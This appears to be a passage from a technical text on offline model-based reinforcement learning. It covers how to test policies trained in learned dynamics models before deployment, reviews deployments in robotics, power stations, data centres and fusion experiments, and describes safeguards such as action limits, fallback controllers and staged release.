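Low disagreement among the networks is only weak reassurance, although high disagreement is a clear warning. The networks may all make the same mistake, and in the ANYmal audit their disagreement greatly understated the error. A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty also learns to favor steps on which these particular networks agree, whether or not they are right, so it will tend to pass the test. It is therefore better to measure disagreement among the networks of a newly trained ensemble.

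### Return in a second model

A stricter test is to fit a second dynamics model to held-out trajectories and run the policy in it. If the policy's return is 100 in the first model and 60 in the second, at least one model predicts this policy's return incorrectly. The second model usually has less data and may be inaccurate, so the engineer should also run an imitation of the old controller in it and compare the result with the return recorded in the log. If the second model doesn't reproduce the logged return, it is no use for testing the new policy.

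This test is good at finding errors that arose by chance. In the earlier example with two actions, the policy chose the worse one if its single noisy record happened to be high. If the held-out data also contain one record of that action, the second model will make the same error only about 16% of the time.

Errors that come from missing data or a shared assumption are harder to find. Suppose the held-out trajectories from the valve contain settings of 1.5 and 2.5, with outputs of 12.75 and 18.75. A straight line through them is $3.75+6a$, which predicts 63.75 at a setting of 10. The first model predicted 63.3, so the two models agree closely, but the plant produces 0. If the held-out settings were 3 and 6 instead, the line would be $18+a$ and would predict 28. That is still far too high, but the disagreement with the first model would alert the engineer to the problem.

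Held-out trajectories are therefore more useful if they come from different operating conditions or a different controller. For each level of data quality in the *NeoRL* benchmark, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) take four policies with similar returns and record the training data with three of them and the test data with the fourth. It also helps to test with a different type of model from the one used for training, since two linear models, for example, will both extrapolate in a straight line.

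A low prediction error on held-out data does not show that a policy trained in the model will perform well. Qin and colleagues fitted several dynamics models, kept the one with the lowest error on held-out data, and trained a policy in it without restraint. On one HalfCheetah dataset, this policy scored −9, while the controller that generated the data scored 6,027. With a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, the policy scored 6,060. Across 51 datasets, the unrestrained policies beat the data-generating controller on 29% and the restrained ones on 65%, even though Qin and colleagues chose the settings for both by testing in the simulator.

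### Learned simulators as judges of robot policies

Robotics researchers have measured how well policies can be evaluated in learned models, mostly models that generate video. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced the method now called WorldGym, in which a model predicts future camera images from earlier ones and a sequence of actions. A vision-language model then classifies whether the robot completed its task. The table compares the success rates with those in LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator used in place of the real system.

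| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar policy, spatial tasks | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Familiar policy, object tasks | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Familiar policy, goal tasks | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Familiar policy, long tasks | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| With noise of 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise of 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

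The dynamics model underestimated the performance of the familiar policy on every group of tasks, even though that policy had produced some of its training data. It overestimated the performance of the noisy versions, whose actions were unlike those in the data. The vision-language model rarely labeled a real failure as a success, so the false successes probably came from the generated video.

Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the ranking of policies, but this is true only among the noisy versions, not when the familiar policy is included. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the familiar policy succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the model. The version with the least noise succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the model. The difference between the two policies in the model is within the measurement error, but the model clearly failed to show that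 the familiar policy was much better. An engineer who compares an old controller with a new policy faces the same problem.

False successes occur partly because robot datasets consist mostly of successful attempts. A model trained on them may show an object rising with the gripper after a missed grasp. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained their model further on altered versions of recorded actions, many of which should fail, and used a second network to penalise implausible videos. Human annotators then judged videos for 160 altered action sequences without knowing which model had made them. The share with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%.

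Li, Li and colleagues also tested DreamTrue as a way to evaluate four policies on three two-armed tasks. The policies succeeded in 96 of 240 attempts in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. DreamTrue and an earlier model, Ctrl-World, generated videos from the starting images and recorded actions of these attempts, and annotators decided whether each video showed a success.

| Measure | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
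|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the simulator's success rates | 0.850 | 0.937 |
| Average error in success rate (percentage points) | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| False successes among 144 failed attempts | 26 | 12 |
| Missed successes among 96 successful attempts | 13 | 11 |

DreamTrue overestimated the overall success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, mainly because its 12 false successes and 11 missed successes nearly cancelled out. The rank correlation covers 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting with ten attempts each, so part of the correlation may come from some tasks being harder than others.

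A more serious limitation is that the policies never received the generated images. The model replayed actions they had already chosen in the simulator, so no policy could react to the model's errors or exploit them. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses the more demanding WorldGym procedure, in which each policy chooses its next action from the generated frames. It compares the results for three policies on 17 tasks with success rates on a real robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports more than 324,000 evaluation rollouts with seven learned models and finds that how reliably they evaluate policies depends on, among other things, the training data, how the model represents actions, and its memory.

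Even if a model's evaluations agree well with real ones, that agreement may not extend to a policy that was optimised in the model. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a modelling artefact. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, note that a learned simulator can be useful for ranking policies and still be unsafe to optimise against. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tests for this more directly by training a policy inside each fixed learned model and then scoring the policy in the original simulator.

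### Estimating the return from the log alone

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from trajectories that another policy produced. It needs no dynamics model, so it can catch some errors that two dynamics models share.

Importance sampling reweights the recorded returns. For $n$ trajectories of $T$ steps, the estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigg(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_\beta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\Bigg)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t^i .$$

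To estimate the new policy's performance from the recorded data, the engineer weights each trajectory by how likely the new policy is to produce it relative to the old controller, so a trajectory that is twice as likely under the new policy counts double. The estimate is right on average if the engineer knows the old controller's action probabilities and that controller had some chance of taking any action the new policy might take in the same state.

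The weakness of importance sampling is that the weights vary enormously over long trajectories. Suppose the old controller chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new policy chooses the first with probability 0.6. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. After 100 steps, it is about 50, which makes 1,000 recorded trajectories only about as informative as 20 from the new policy. The two policies in this example differ only slightly, and 100 steps is short by industrial standards. The published version of *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a power network that makes a decision every five minutes. If its log is split by week, it gains 52 trajectories a year, each with about 2,000 decisions.

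The problem is worse with a deterministic controller, because if it never takes the actions that the new policy prefers, the log has no trajectories to reweight. Qin, Zhang and colleagues note that working controllers are usually close to deterministic.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids the long product of ratios by learning the new policy's Q-function through bootstrapping. Starting from an arbitrary $Q_0$, it repeatedly solves a regression problem,

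$$Q_{j+1}=\arg\min_Q\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal D}\Big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\,Q_j\big(s',\pi(s')\big)\Big)^2,$$

and finally averages the result over the $n$ starting states:

$$\hat J_{\text{FQE}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Q\big(s_0^i,\pi(s_0^i)\big).$$

FQE keeps the policy fixed, so unlike training, it does not push the policy toward actions with inflated values. But each target needs the value of the policy's action in the next state. If the log contains nothing similar, the network has to extrapolate, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. The valve example has only one step, so FQE amounts to fitting the output as a function of the setting. A straight-line fit predicts 63.3 at a setting of 10, the same as the dynamics model. Agreement between FQE and the model return is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good, while a large disagreement is a reason not to deploy it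 yet.

### Choosing a policy offline

An engineer who has trained many policies and can deploy only one needs a correct ranking more than accurate return estimates. Qin and colleagues tested FQE for this purpose on nine datasets from Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. For each dataset, they saved hundreds of policies from several algorithms and used those from the second half of training as candidates. They scaled the real returns so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best 1.

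The rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the real returns averaged −0.005. The policy with the highest estimate scored 0.091 on average, while a random choice would have scored 0.430. Even the best of FQE's top five averaged only 0.334. Selecting by FQE was worse than choosing at random, so FQE probably greatly overestimated the values of some bad policies and ranked them highest.

These results cover one robot and one set of FQE settings. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports more encouraging results, with a selection strategy that worked well on several difficult tasks. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this strategy still required tuning FQE on the real environment and that the study covered only imitation and two value-based algorithms. Better FQE settings might have improved the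 Walker2d results, but an engineer with only logged data could not have identified them.

The choice of baseline also matters. Qin and colleagues added noise to about a fifth of the recorded actions on the simulated robots to imitate human error. On the high-quality Hopper data, the controller scored 2,294 without noise and 1,551 with it. One policy trained on this data scored 1,894, which is better than the average of the recorded data but worse than the controller without noise.

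Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark's successor, *NeoRL-2*, which has seven simulated tasks with features such as delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety constraints. They found that current methods often struggle to outperform the policy that collected the data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) later reported the best result on four of the seven datasets. In its comparison, the strongest earlier method was TD3+BC, a model-free algorithm that partly imitates the recorded data, ahead of the model-based RAMBO and MOBILE. If few candidate policies beat the one that collected the data, an unreliable selection method will often replace that policy with a worse one.

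### Fully offline selection with SOReL and TOReL

Fellows and colleagues propose two methods that use only the log to choose settings. One of them, SOReL, trains a policy with memory on an ensemble that represents many plausible models, as NEUBAY does. It then runs the policy in models drawn from the ensemble and uses the median return to estimate the real return. The spread of the returns indicates how reliable the estimate is.

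SOReL first checks the ensemble itself. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average prediction of the networks, $\mu_b$ the prediction of network $b$, and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The check compares two quantities, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal E=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|\bar\mu(s,a)-s'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right],\qquad \mathcal V=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|\mu_b(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

$\mathcal E$ measures the ensemble's error and $\mathcal V$ measures how much its members disagree. If the model also predicts rewards, they enter in the same way. The engineer tunes the dynamics model until the sum is small and the two terms are about equal. If $\mathcal E$ is much larger than $\mathcal V$, the ensemble is overconfident. The engineer then chooses the policy training settings that give the highest median return.

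Fellows and colleagues prove that the sum, which they call the posterior information loss, limits how far the policy can fall short of the best one. The bound is too loose to provide a usable number. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a sum of 0.01, it allows a shortfall about 1.6 times the largest possible. The proof also needs the model's error on the states that policies visit, but in practice the engineer can measure it only on the log. Like other tests based on the log, SOReL can therefore miss model errors on states that the policy visits but the log doesn't cover.

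In experiments with datasets collected for broad coverage, SOReL's estimates were much closer to the real return than FQE's. SOReL's average error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for FQE. The HalfCheetah figures leave out the small datasets on which the check had failed. SOReL's errors tended to be underestimates, which are safer than overestimates. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that estimates are inevitably biased when coverage is limited, as it is in most plant logs.

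TOReL applies the same idea to other algorithms and uses the predicted return only to rank their settings. Its predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with real returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. Fellows and colleagues also tried other forms of off-policy evaluation on ten of the 28 tasks. TOReL's correlation was strong on six of the ten, FQE's on four and importance sampling's on one. On every dataset, the settings TOReL chose did at least as well as those chosen by the other methods. An algorithm that tuned settings by running policies in the simulator needed 5,000 to 36,000 steps to match TOReL on four datasets and did not match it on a fifth.

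TOReL is thus a better guide than FQE, but on more than a third of the tasks its ranking was not clearly related to the real one. TOReL is probably most reliable for model-free policies, which were not trained in the model used to evaluate them. For MOPO and MOReL, the same dynamics model can be used for both training and selection, so a policy that exploits the model may also rank highest.

### Trials on the real system

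Only trials on the real system measure the real return directly, but they are the most expensive test, so there are usually few of them. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trains robot policies in a learned model and tests them on real arms through AutoEval. AutoEval is an automated facility in which a separate policy resets the scene after each attempt, and most plants have nothing comparable.

With few trials, a success rate is very uncertain. If a policy succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

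$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

If a policy succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 58% to 92%. This does not show that the policy is better than an old controller that succeeds 70% of the time, because 70% lies inside the interval. With 64 successes in 80 trials, the interval narrows to about 70% to 87%.

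Detecting rare failures takes even more trials. After 20 runs without damage, a damage rate of up to 14% is compatible with the results at the 95% level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without damage. Trials also provide no evidence about conditions that did not occur during them, or about harm that appears later, such as thermal stress from overusing boost on a turbine.

Alternating the new policy with the old controller under matching conditions gives a more precise comparison from the same number of trials. Suppose each one's return has a standard deviation of 30 between episodes, and their returns under the same conditions have a correlation of 0.8. The difference in return then has a standard deviation of 42 for two unrelated episodes but only 19 for a matched pair. One matched pair therefore estimates the average difference about as precisely as five unmatched pairs.

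### Selection as a second source of overfitting

Choosing among trained policies can cause overfitting even if training did not. The optimiser's curse applies to the choice of algorithm, penalty strength, checkpoint and random seed, whether the scores come from real trials or from a model.

Benchmark results have this problem because researchers commonly tune settings on the true environment, as Ni and colleagues did for NEUBAY. The methods they compared it with had the same advantage. Published scores therefore overstate what an engineer with only a log would get. MOPO's results suggest this, since its average is much lower without separate tuning for each dataset. The order of the methods might change too, because scores would fall most for those most sensitive to their settings.

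A simple example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose an engineer tests ten equally good policies for ten episodes each, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 30. Each policy's average return then has a standard error of $30/\sqrt{10}\approx9.5$. The highest of ten independent averages exceeds the true mean return by 1.54 standard errors on average, so the winner's score is about 14.6 too high.

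Running more episodes with the winning policy corrects this error only if the engineer discards the old ones. Ten new episodes alone give a score that is right on average, but combining them with the ten used to choose the policy would still leave the score 7.3 too high. Likewise, once the engineer has used held-out trajectories to choose a model or a policy, a final offline estimate needs trajectories that were not used in that choice.

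The final trials must therefore be new. The engineer should fix their number in advance and run only the chosen policy and the old controller. If the result is disappointing and the engineer adjusts the training in response, those trials have become part of the selection, and the next policy must be tested in new ones.

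## What happened when such policies were deployed

Few policies trained entirely in learned models have reached physical machines. Besides the ANYmal hardware test, the published cases include a soft robot arm, coal-fired power stations, data centres, a fusion experiment, and robot arms that learned from generated video. The evidence ranges from a few dozen grasping attempts to 2,000 hours of operation.

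### A soft robot arm

In *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Soft Robotics*, Kaundinya, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a 30-centimetre silicone arm that bends when air pressure expands the chambers inside it. No simulator reproduces this arm faithfully, and learning by trial and error on the hardware was impractical because heavy use damages soft material. Training took three hours in the learned model, and they estimate that it would have taken three years on the arm.

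Kaundinya and colleagues recorded a 2.2-hour log by applying 400 random pressure settings for 20 seconds each while cameras tracked the arm's tip and middle. After each change, the arm swung and then settled into a new resting position. In the dynamics model, a cubic polynomial gives the resting position for each pressure setting, and a quadratic differential equation in six variables describes how the arm approaches it. This form comes from dynamical systems theory. If a system's vibrations die out much faster than the commands change, its motion quickly collapses onto a low-dimensional surface, where a small set of equations can describe it. Fitting the model's 6,924 parameters to the data takes five minutes.

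For comparison, policies were also trained in two neural network dynamics models of the kind Li and colleagues developed for legged robots. The recurrent network had 4.8 million parameters and took 13 hours to fit, and the transformer had 1.7 million and took 100 hours. These two policies and the one trained in the polynomial model then steered the real arm's tip around a figure of eight and a square at three speeds, ten times per track, without fine-tuning on the hardware. The policy from the polynomial model had a 40% lower tracking error than the better network policy.

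The training included no uncertainty penalty, so the form of the model was the main restraint on the policy. All three policies converged in their own models, but on the arm the two network policies oscillated and bent it into extreme shapes. This behavior is consistent with model exploitation, but the study doesn't measure exploitation directly. It reports the model return only as training curves and the hardware result only as a distance from the track.

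The result supports limiting what a dynamics model can represent, but the limits have to match the system, and having few parameters does not ensure that. In the valve example, a two-parameter straight line misled the optimiser, but a three-parameter quadratic would not have. In the soft arm's model, an arm at its resting position stays there under constant pressure, whatever the coefficients. A neural network has to learn this from data and may get it wrong at pressures missing from the log.

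The comparison with the networks was slightly uneven because they learned from a different recording of the same length, in which the pressures varied continuously. More data might also have helped them catch up. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement. A controller that replanned at every step with the same polynomial model had an error 25% higher than the trained policy's, but still about 25% lower than the better network policy's if the averages cover the same tracks. The tests also involved no contact with objects. Contact changes the dynamics abruptly, and a smooth polynomial would describe that change badly.

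### Power stations

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that advises operators at four coal-fired power stations in China. For each generating unit, the researchers used one to two years of records from more than 700 sensors. Merging related readings and resampling them to one row every 20 to 30 seconds produced one to two million rows, with 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2.

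The dynamics model is a recurrent network with three parts, which represent how the plant grinds coal, burns it and circulates steam. Effects pass from one part to the next in the same order as in the plant. This structure restricts the model less than the soft arm's equations do, but like them, it builds in knowledge that the log might not contain.

Two checks restrain the policy. The algorithm adds small random disturbances to each simulated state and action and discards the step if the model's prediction varies too much. For the remaining steps, a variational autoencoder estimates how common the state and action are in the log. If this density $p$ is below a threshold $l$, the algorithm reduces the reward to

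$$\hat r=\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l-p)},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula requires positive rewards, which this plant's reward formula provides. With negative rewards, such as the costs in the turbine example, dividing would make unfamiliar conditions more attractive.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues also train a separate Q-function for violations of the limits on load, pressure and temperature, and keep the expected total of violations below a threshold. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, warn that constraints that hold only on average are typically insufficient for engineering systems. A policy can keep the average below the threshold and still exceed a pressure limit dangerously once a month.

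In the plant tests, human operators adjusted the controls according to the policy's recommendations. Most tests lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

| Power station | Load (MW) | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

Zhan, Xu and colleagues estimate that an efficiency gain of half a percentage point, if sustained, saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But each reported gain compares the highest efficiency during the test with the efficiency at the start. A fluctuating reading will usually rise above its starting value at some point even if nothing has changed, so the average gain was probably smaller. There was also no matching period under the old way of working, and operators may run a plant more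 carefully during a test. Other measurements do suggest a real improvement. In the 200-megawatt test, for example, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to 128.1°C, so less heat was escaping.

The paper reports the model's prediction errors for the plants, but no model return. The reported root mean squared error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible, so the values labelled as root mean squared errors are probably mean squared errors.

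### Data-centre cooling

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence because its tests were much longer. The team ran 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, and the policy controlled the air-cooling units directly instead of advising an operator. It reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14% to 21% without violating any safety or operating limits. The dynamics model again had built-in structure, with a network that follows the physical connections inside the server room.

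Savings in other cooling projects vary widely. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022), by DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. An earlier report put the reduction in Google's own cooling energy at 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), later work criticised that figure because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. Percentages from different sites are hard to compare because there is more energy to save where the old controller was badly tuned.

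*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. It also finds that papers rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to the energy actually saved, so engineers cannot tell from them how accurate a model needs to be.

### Fusion experiments

DIII-D in San Diego is a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Ian Char and colleagues (2023) fitted a dynamics model to about 15,000 of the machine's past shots, as its short experiments are called. They trained a policy in this model to reach targets for the plasma's pressure and rotation using the machine's eight neutral beams, which heat the plasma and make it rotate. They then tried the policy on DIII-D, in one of the first tests on a tokamak of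 a feedback controller that had learned only from historical data.

In *Avoiding Fusion Plasma Tearing Instability with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaemin Seo and colleagues (2024) addressed a more dangerous problem, the tearing instability, which disturbs the magnetic field that holds the plasma and can end the shot abruptly. Their model predicts both the plasma pressure and the likelihood of such an instability. The policy earns reward for high pressure as long as the predicted likelihood stays below a threshold. On DIII-D, it kept the likelihood below the threshold even in unfavourable conditions. However, that likelihood is a model's estimate, so a policy could also keep it low by exploiting the model's errors. Counting actual instabilities would be a better test, but rare ones take many shots to measure.

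### Robot policies trained in generated video

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs a robot's movements. Engineers usually train it to imitate human demonstrations. To improve it further without using the robot, some researchers train it inside a video model like those used to evaluate policies. A classifier labels each attempt as a success or failure based on the generated images.

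The false successes that distort evaluation do more harm in training. When the video model shows a grasp succeeding that would fail in reality, training makes the bad movement more likely. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) call such false predictions hallucinations and try to limit their effect.

WoVR starts some of its rollouts shortly before the point where the policy usually fails, such as the closing of the gripper. The video model receives real recorded frames up to the start of the rollout, so its errors have little time to build up before that point. It also receives the first frame of the episode at every step, which keeps the scene from drifting. In the simulated experiments, WoVR refits the video model once during training, using new attempts by the improved policy.

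Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of refitting on two sets of tasks in the LIBERO simulator.

| Attempts used to fit the video model | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

A thousand more attempts by the old policy added less than two percentage points, while a thousand by the new policy added almost seven. Before the refit, success in the video model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, but afterwards the two moved closer together. Keeping the refit but removing the late starting points lowered the average to 79.7%.

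HaWMPO keeps the video model fixed and adds a network that scores every eight generated frames for signs of hallucination. To train this network, Chen and colleagues generated videos from recorded actions and compared them with what had really happened, in appearance, depth, movement and image quality. The algorithm then reduces the reward $R$ according to the score $H$, which lies between 0 and 1:

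$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R.$$

On 50 human-labelled clips, the network scored a hallucinated clip higher than a faithful one about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did worse than guessing, at 31%, so a sharp picture does not indicate that the prediction is right.

At the main setting of $\alpha=0.3$, HaWMPO's penalty can make the policy prefer believable successes to doubtful ones. But a false success given the maximum penalty still receives 70% of the full reward, while a failure receives nothing. On one of three LIBERO task sets, the policy scored 61.6% with this penalty and 64.0% without it. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 raised the score to 66.2%, but an engineer without a simulator could not have used test results to choose that value.

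Both studies then tested policies on real robots. The baseline in the WoVR tests was WMPO, which trains in a video model without WoVR's precautions.

| Robot | Attempts per policy | Starting policy | Comparison method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, three tasks | 90 | 51.1% | WMPO: 64.5% | WoVR: 80.0% |
| Piper arm, three tasks | 90 | 15.5% | WMPO: 18.9% | WoVR: 28.9% |
| Piper arm, stronger starting policy | 90 | 34.4% | Not tested | WoVR: 56.7% |
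| G1 robot, two tasks | 40 | 67.5% | WoVR: 72.5% | HaWMPO: 80.0% |

The improvement on the Franka arm is too large to plausibly be due to chance. It may even be understated, because Jiang and colleagues chose the starting policy by its real-world results, which tends to inflate the chosen policy's score. The gain on the less precise Piper arm with the weaker starting policy is less certain, at 12 more successes in 90 attempts. On the G1, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, against 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. With so few attempts, chance could easily explain these differences.

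For the hardware tests, Jiang and colleagues fitted the video model to 120 real attempts per task on the Franka and 180 to 210 on the Piper, and did not refit it after training had begun. The attempts came from several versions of the policy, taken from different stages of imitation training. These versions acted differently, so the recordings covered more situations than one finished policy would have. An operator of a dangerous machine may not be able to collect such data, since it requires running half-trained policies.

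### Minecraft from recorded play

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap introduced in 2025, learned to play Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. Its policy first learned to imitate the players and was then trained further in a learned video model, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation. When tested in the actual game, it became the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training. Obtaining a diamond requires a long sequence of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe, and can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

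The policy found diamonds in only 0.7% of games. This is impressive for a task that earlier agents had not completed from recordings alone, but a policy with that success rate would be useless for controlling a machine. Mistakes also matter less in the game than in a power station, because a policy that fails in 99 games can start another.

### What the published cases leave out

None of the papers on the soft arm, DeepThermal, WoVR and HaWMPO reports the same policy's scores in the model and on the hardware in comparable units. WoVR comes closest, but its success curves compare the video model with the LIBERO simulator. The papers show that the policies worked, but not how much the models overestimated their performance. Publishing both scores would take little extra work, since the researchers must run the policy in the model anyway.

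Failed deployments are seldom published. Companies have little reason to write papers about disappointing policies, and researchers tend to publish methods that beat their baselines. The successes above therefore show that the approach can work, but not how often it does, and their average improvement is not a reliable forecast for a new plant.

### Operating limits

A policy that did well in every offline test can still meet conditions that the log lacks, so the plant needs protection that does not depend on the dynamics model being right. A limit on the policy's actions is the simplest form. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024), in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, build such limits into the policy itself. At each step they calculate the smallest and largest actions, $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$, that keep the controlled settings within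 bounds. They then rescale the policy's output $a$ from its normal range $[a_{\text{low}},a_{\text{high}}]$ to the permitted one:

$$a'=a_{\min}+(a_{\max}-a_{\min})\,\frac{a-a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}}-a_{\text{low}}}.$$

If a setting is at 65, its upper limit is 70, and the policy may normally change it by up to 10 in either direction, the permitted changes run from −10 to 5. Rescaling the policy's output to this range turns 10 into 5 and 0 into −2.5, and leaves −10 unchanged. The same rescaling applies during training, so the policy learns to allow for it.

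This method requires a known linear relation between the action and the variable it limits, so it can keep a valve position or a motor speed within bounds, but not a temperature that responds slowly and in a complicated way. For such variables, Bloor and colleagues describe a layered design in which the learned policy chooses target values and a conventional model predictive controller decides how to reach them within the limits. One reason to keep the conventional controller is that standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a plant will remain stable.

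Correcting unsafe actions can also work better than penalising violations in the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* describes a cooling system that starts from imitation and corrects unsafe actions after the policy chooses them. It had far fewer temperature violations than a system that relied on the reward alone, and still saved substantial energy.

### A fallback controller and a staged release

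The old controller should stay ready to take over. Sensible triggers include a measurement reaching its limit, a sensor fault, ensemble disagreement above the threshold from the offline tests, and a large difference between the predicted and actual next states. The last check is available only during operation, and it can catch errors that all the networks share. The trigger must act early enough for the old controller to recover. If that controller has never brought the turbine back from a certain temperature, switching to it at that temperature is not safe.

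A staged release limits what a mistake can cost:

1. The policy calculates actions while the old controller runs the plant. This reveals faulty sensor connections, wrong units and extreme actions, but not how the plant would respond.
2. Operators receive the actions as advice, as in DeepThermal, and record which ones they reject and why.
3. The policy controls the plant for short periods within narrow limits, with an operator present.
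4. The engineer widens the limits and lengthens the periods after each successful stage.

When a policy only advises operators, they may reject its riskiest recommendations. The trial results then reflect the policy and the operators together, and the policy may do worse alone. The engineer should also keep tracking slow damage, such as thermal stress, after the trial ends.

### Refitting on new data

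Deploying a new policy produces records of how the plant responds to it, which the original log lacked. Najib and colleagues study a cycle in which the engineer trains policies, runs them, adds the new records to the log and trains again. They tested it on the simulated Industrial Benchmark, starting from only 1,000 random steps with three settings kept between 30 and 70. In each round, they trained ten policies and ran each for 200 steps.

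In one version, an extra term in the objective rewards the policies for producing different trajectories, so that together they cover more conditions. One policy is exempt from this term, and its cost is used to measure progress.

| Round | Cost without the extra term | Cost with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 216.5 | 216.5 |
| 1 | 203.5 | 204.3 |
| 2 | 194.0 | 190.6 |
| 3 | 189.2 | 186.5 |
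| 4 | 188.9 | 182.7 |

Most of the benefit came from repeating the cycle. The extra term lowered the final cost by another 6.2, but the standard errors were 4.8 and 1.2, so the difference might be due to chance. Najib and colleagues also plotted the model's predicted cost beside the true cost, and the two agreed better when the policies had explored different conditions.

In a second experiment, the log came from a controller that held the three settings near 50, with some random variation. A penalty replaced the fixed limits as the way to keep the new policies close to recorded behaviour. With the extra term, the cost fell from 234.0 to 198.7 in the first round, but only to 194.0 by the third. An operator might reasonably stop after one round, since each further round means running nine policies partly to gather information.

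Refitting is also necessary because plants change. Zhan, Xu and colleagues left very old records out of DeepThermal's training data, since worn equipment behaves differently, and designed the system to be retrained every few months. But old data may contain the only records of a rare fault. An engineer can keep those records and give the model the equipment's age or maintenance history as an input.

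A refitted model needs the same checks as the original, because refitting can improve a model's short-range predictions and still make it unusable for policy training, as it did in the ANYmal audit. The previous policy should stay in use until a policy trained on the refitted model has passed fresh trials.
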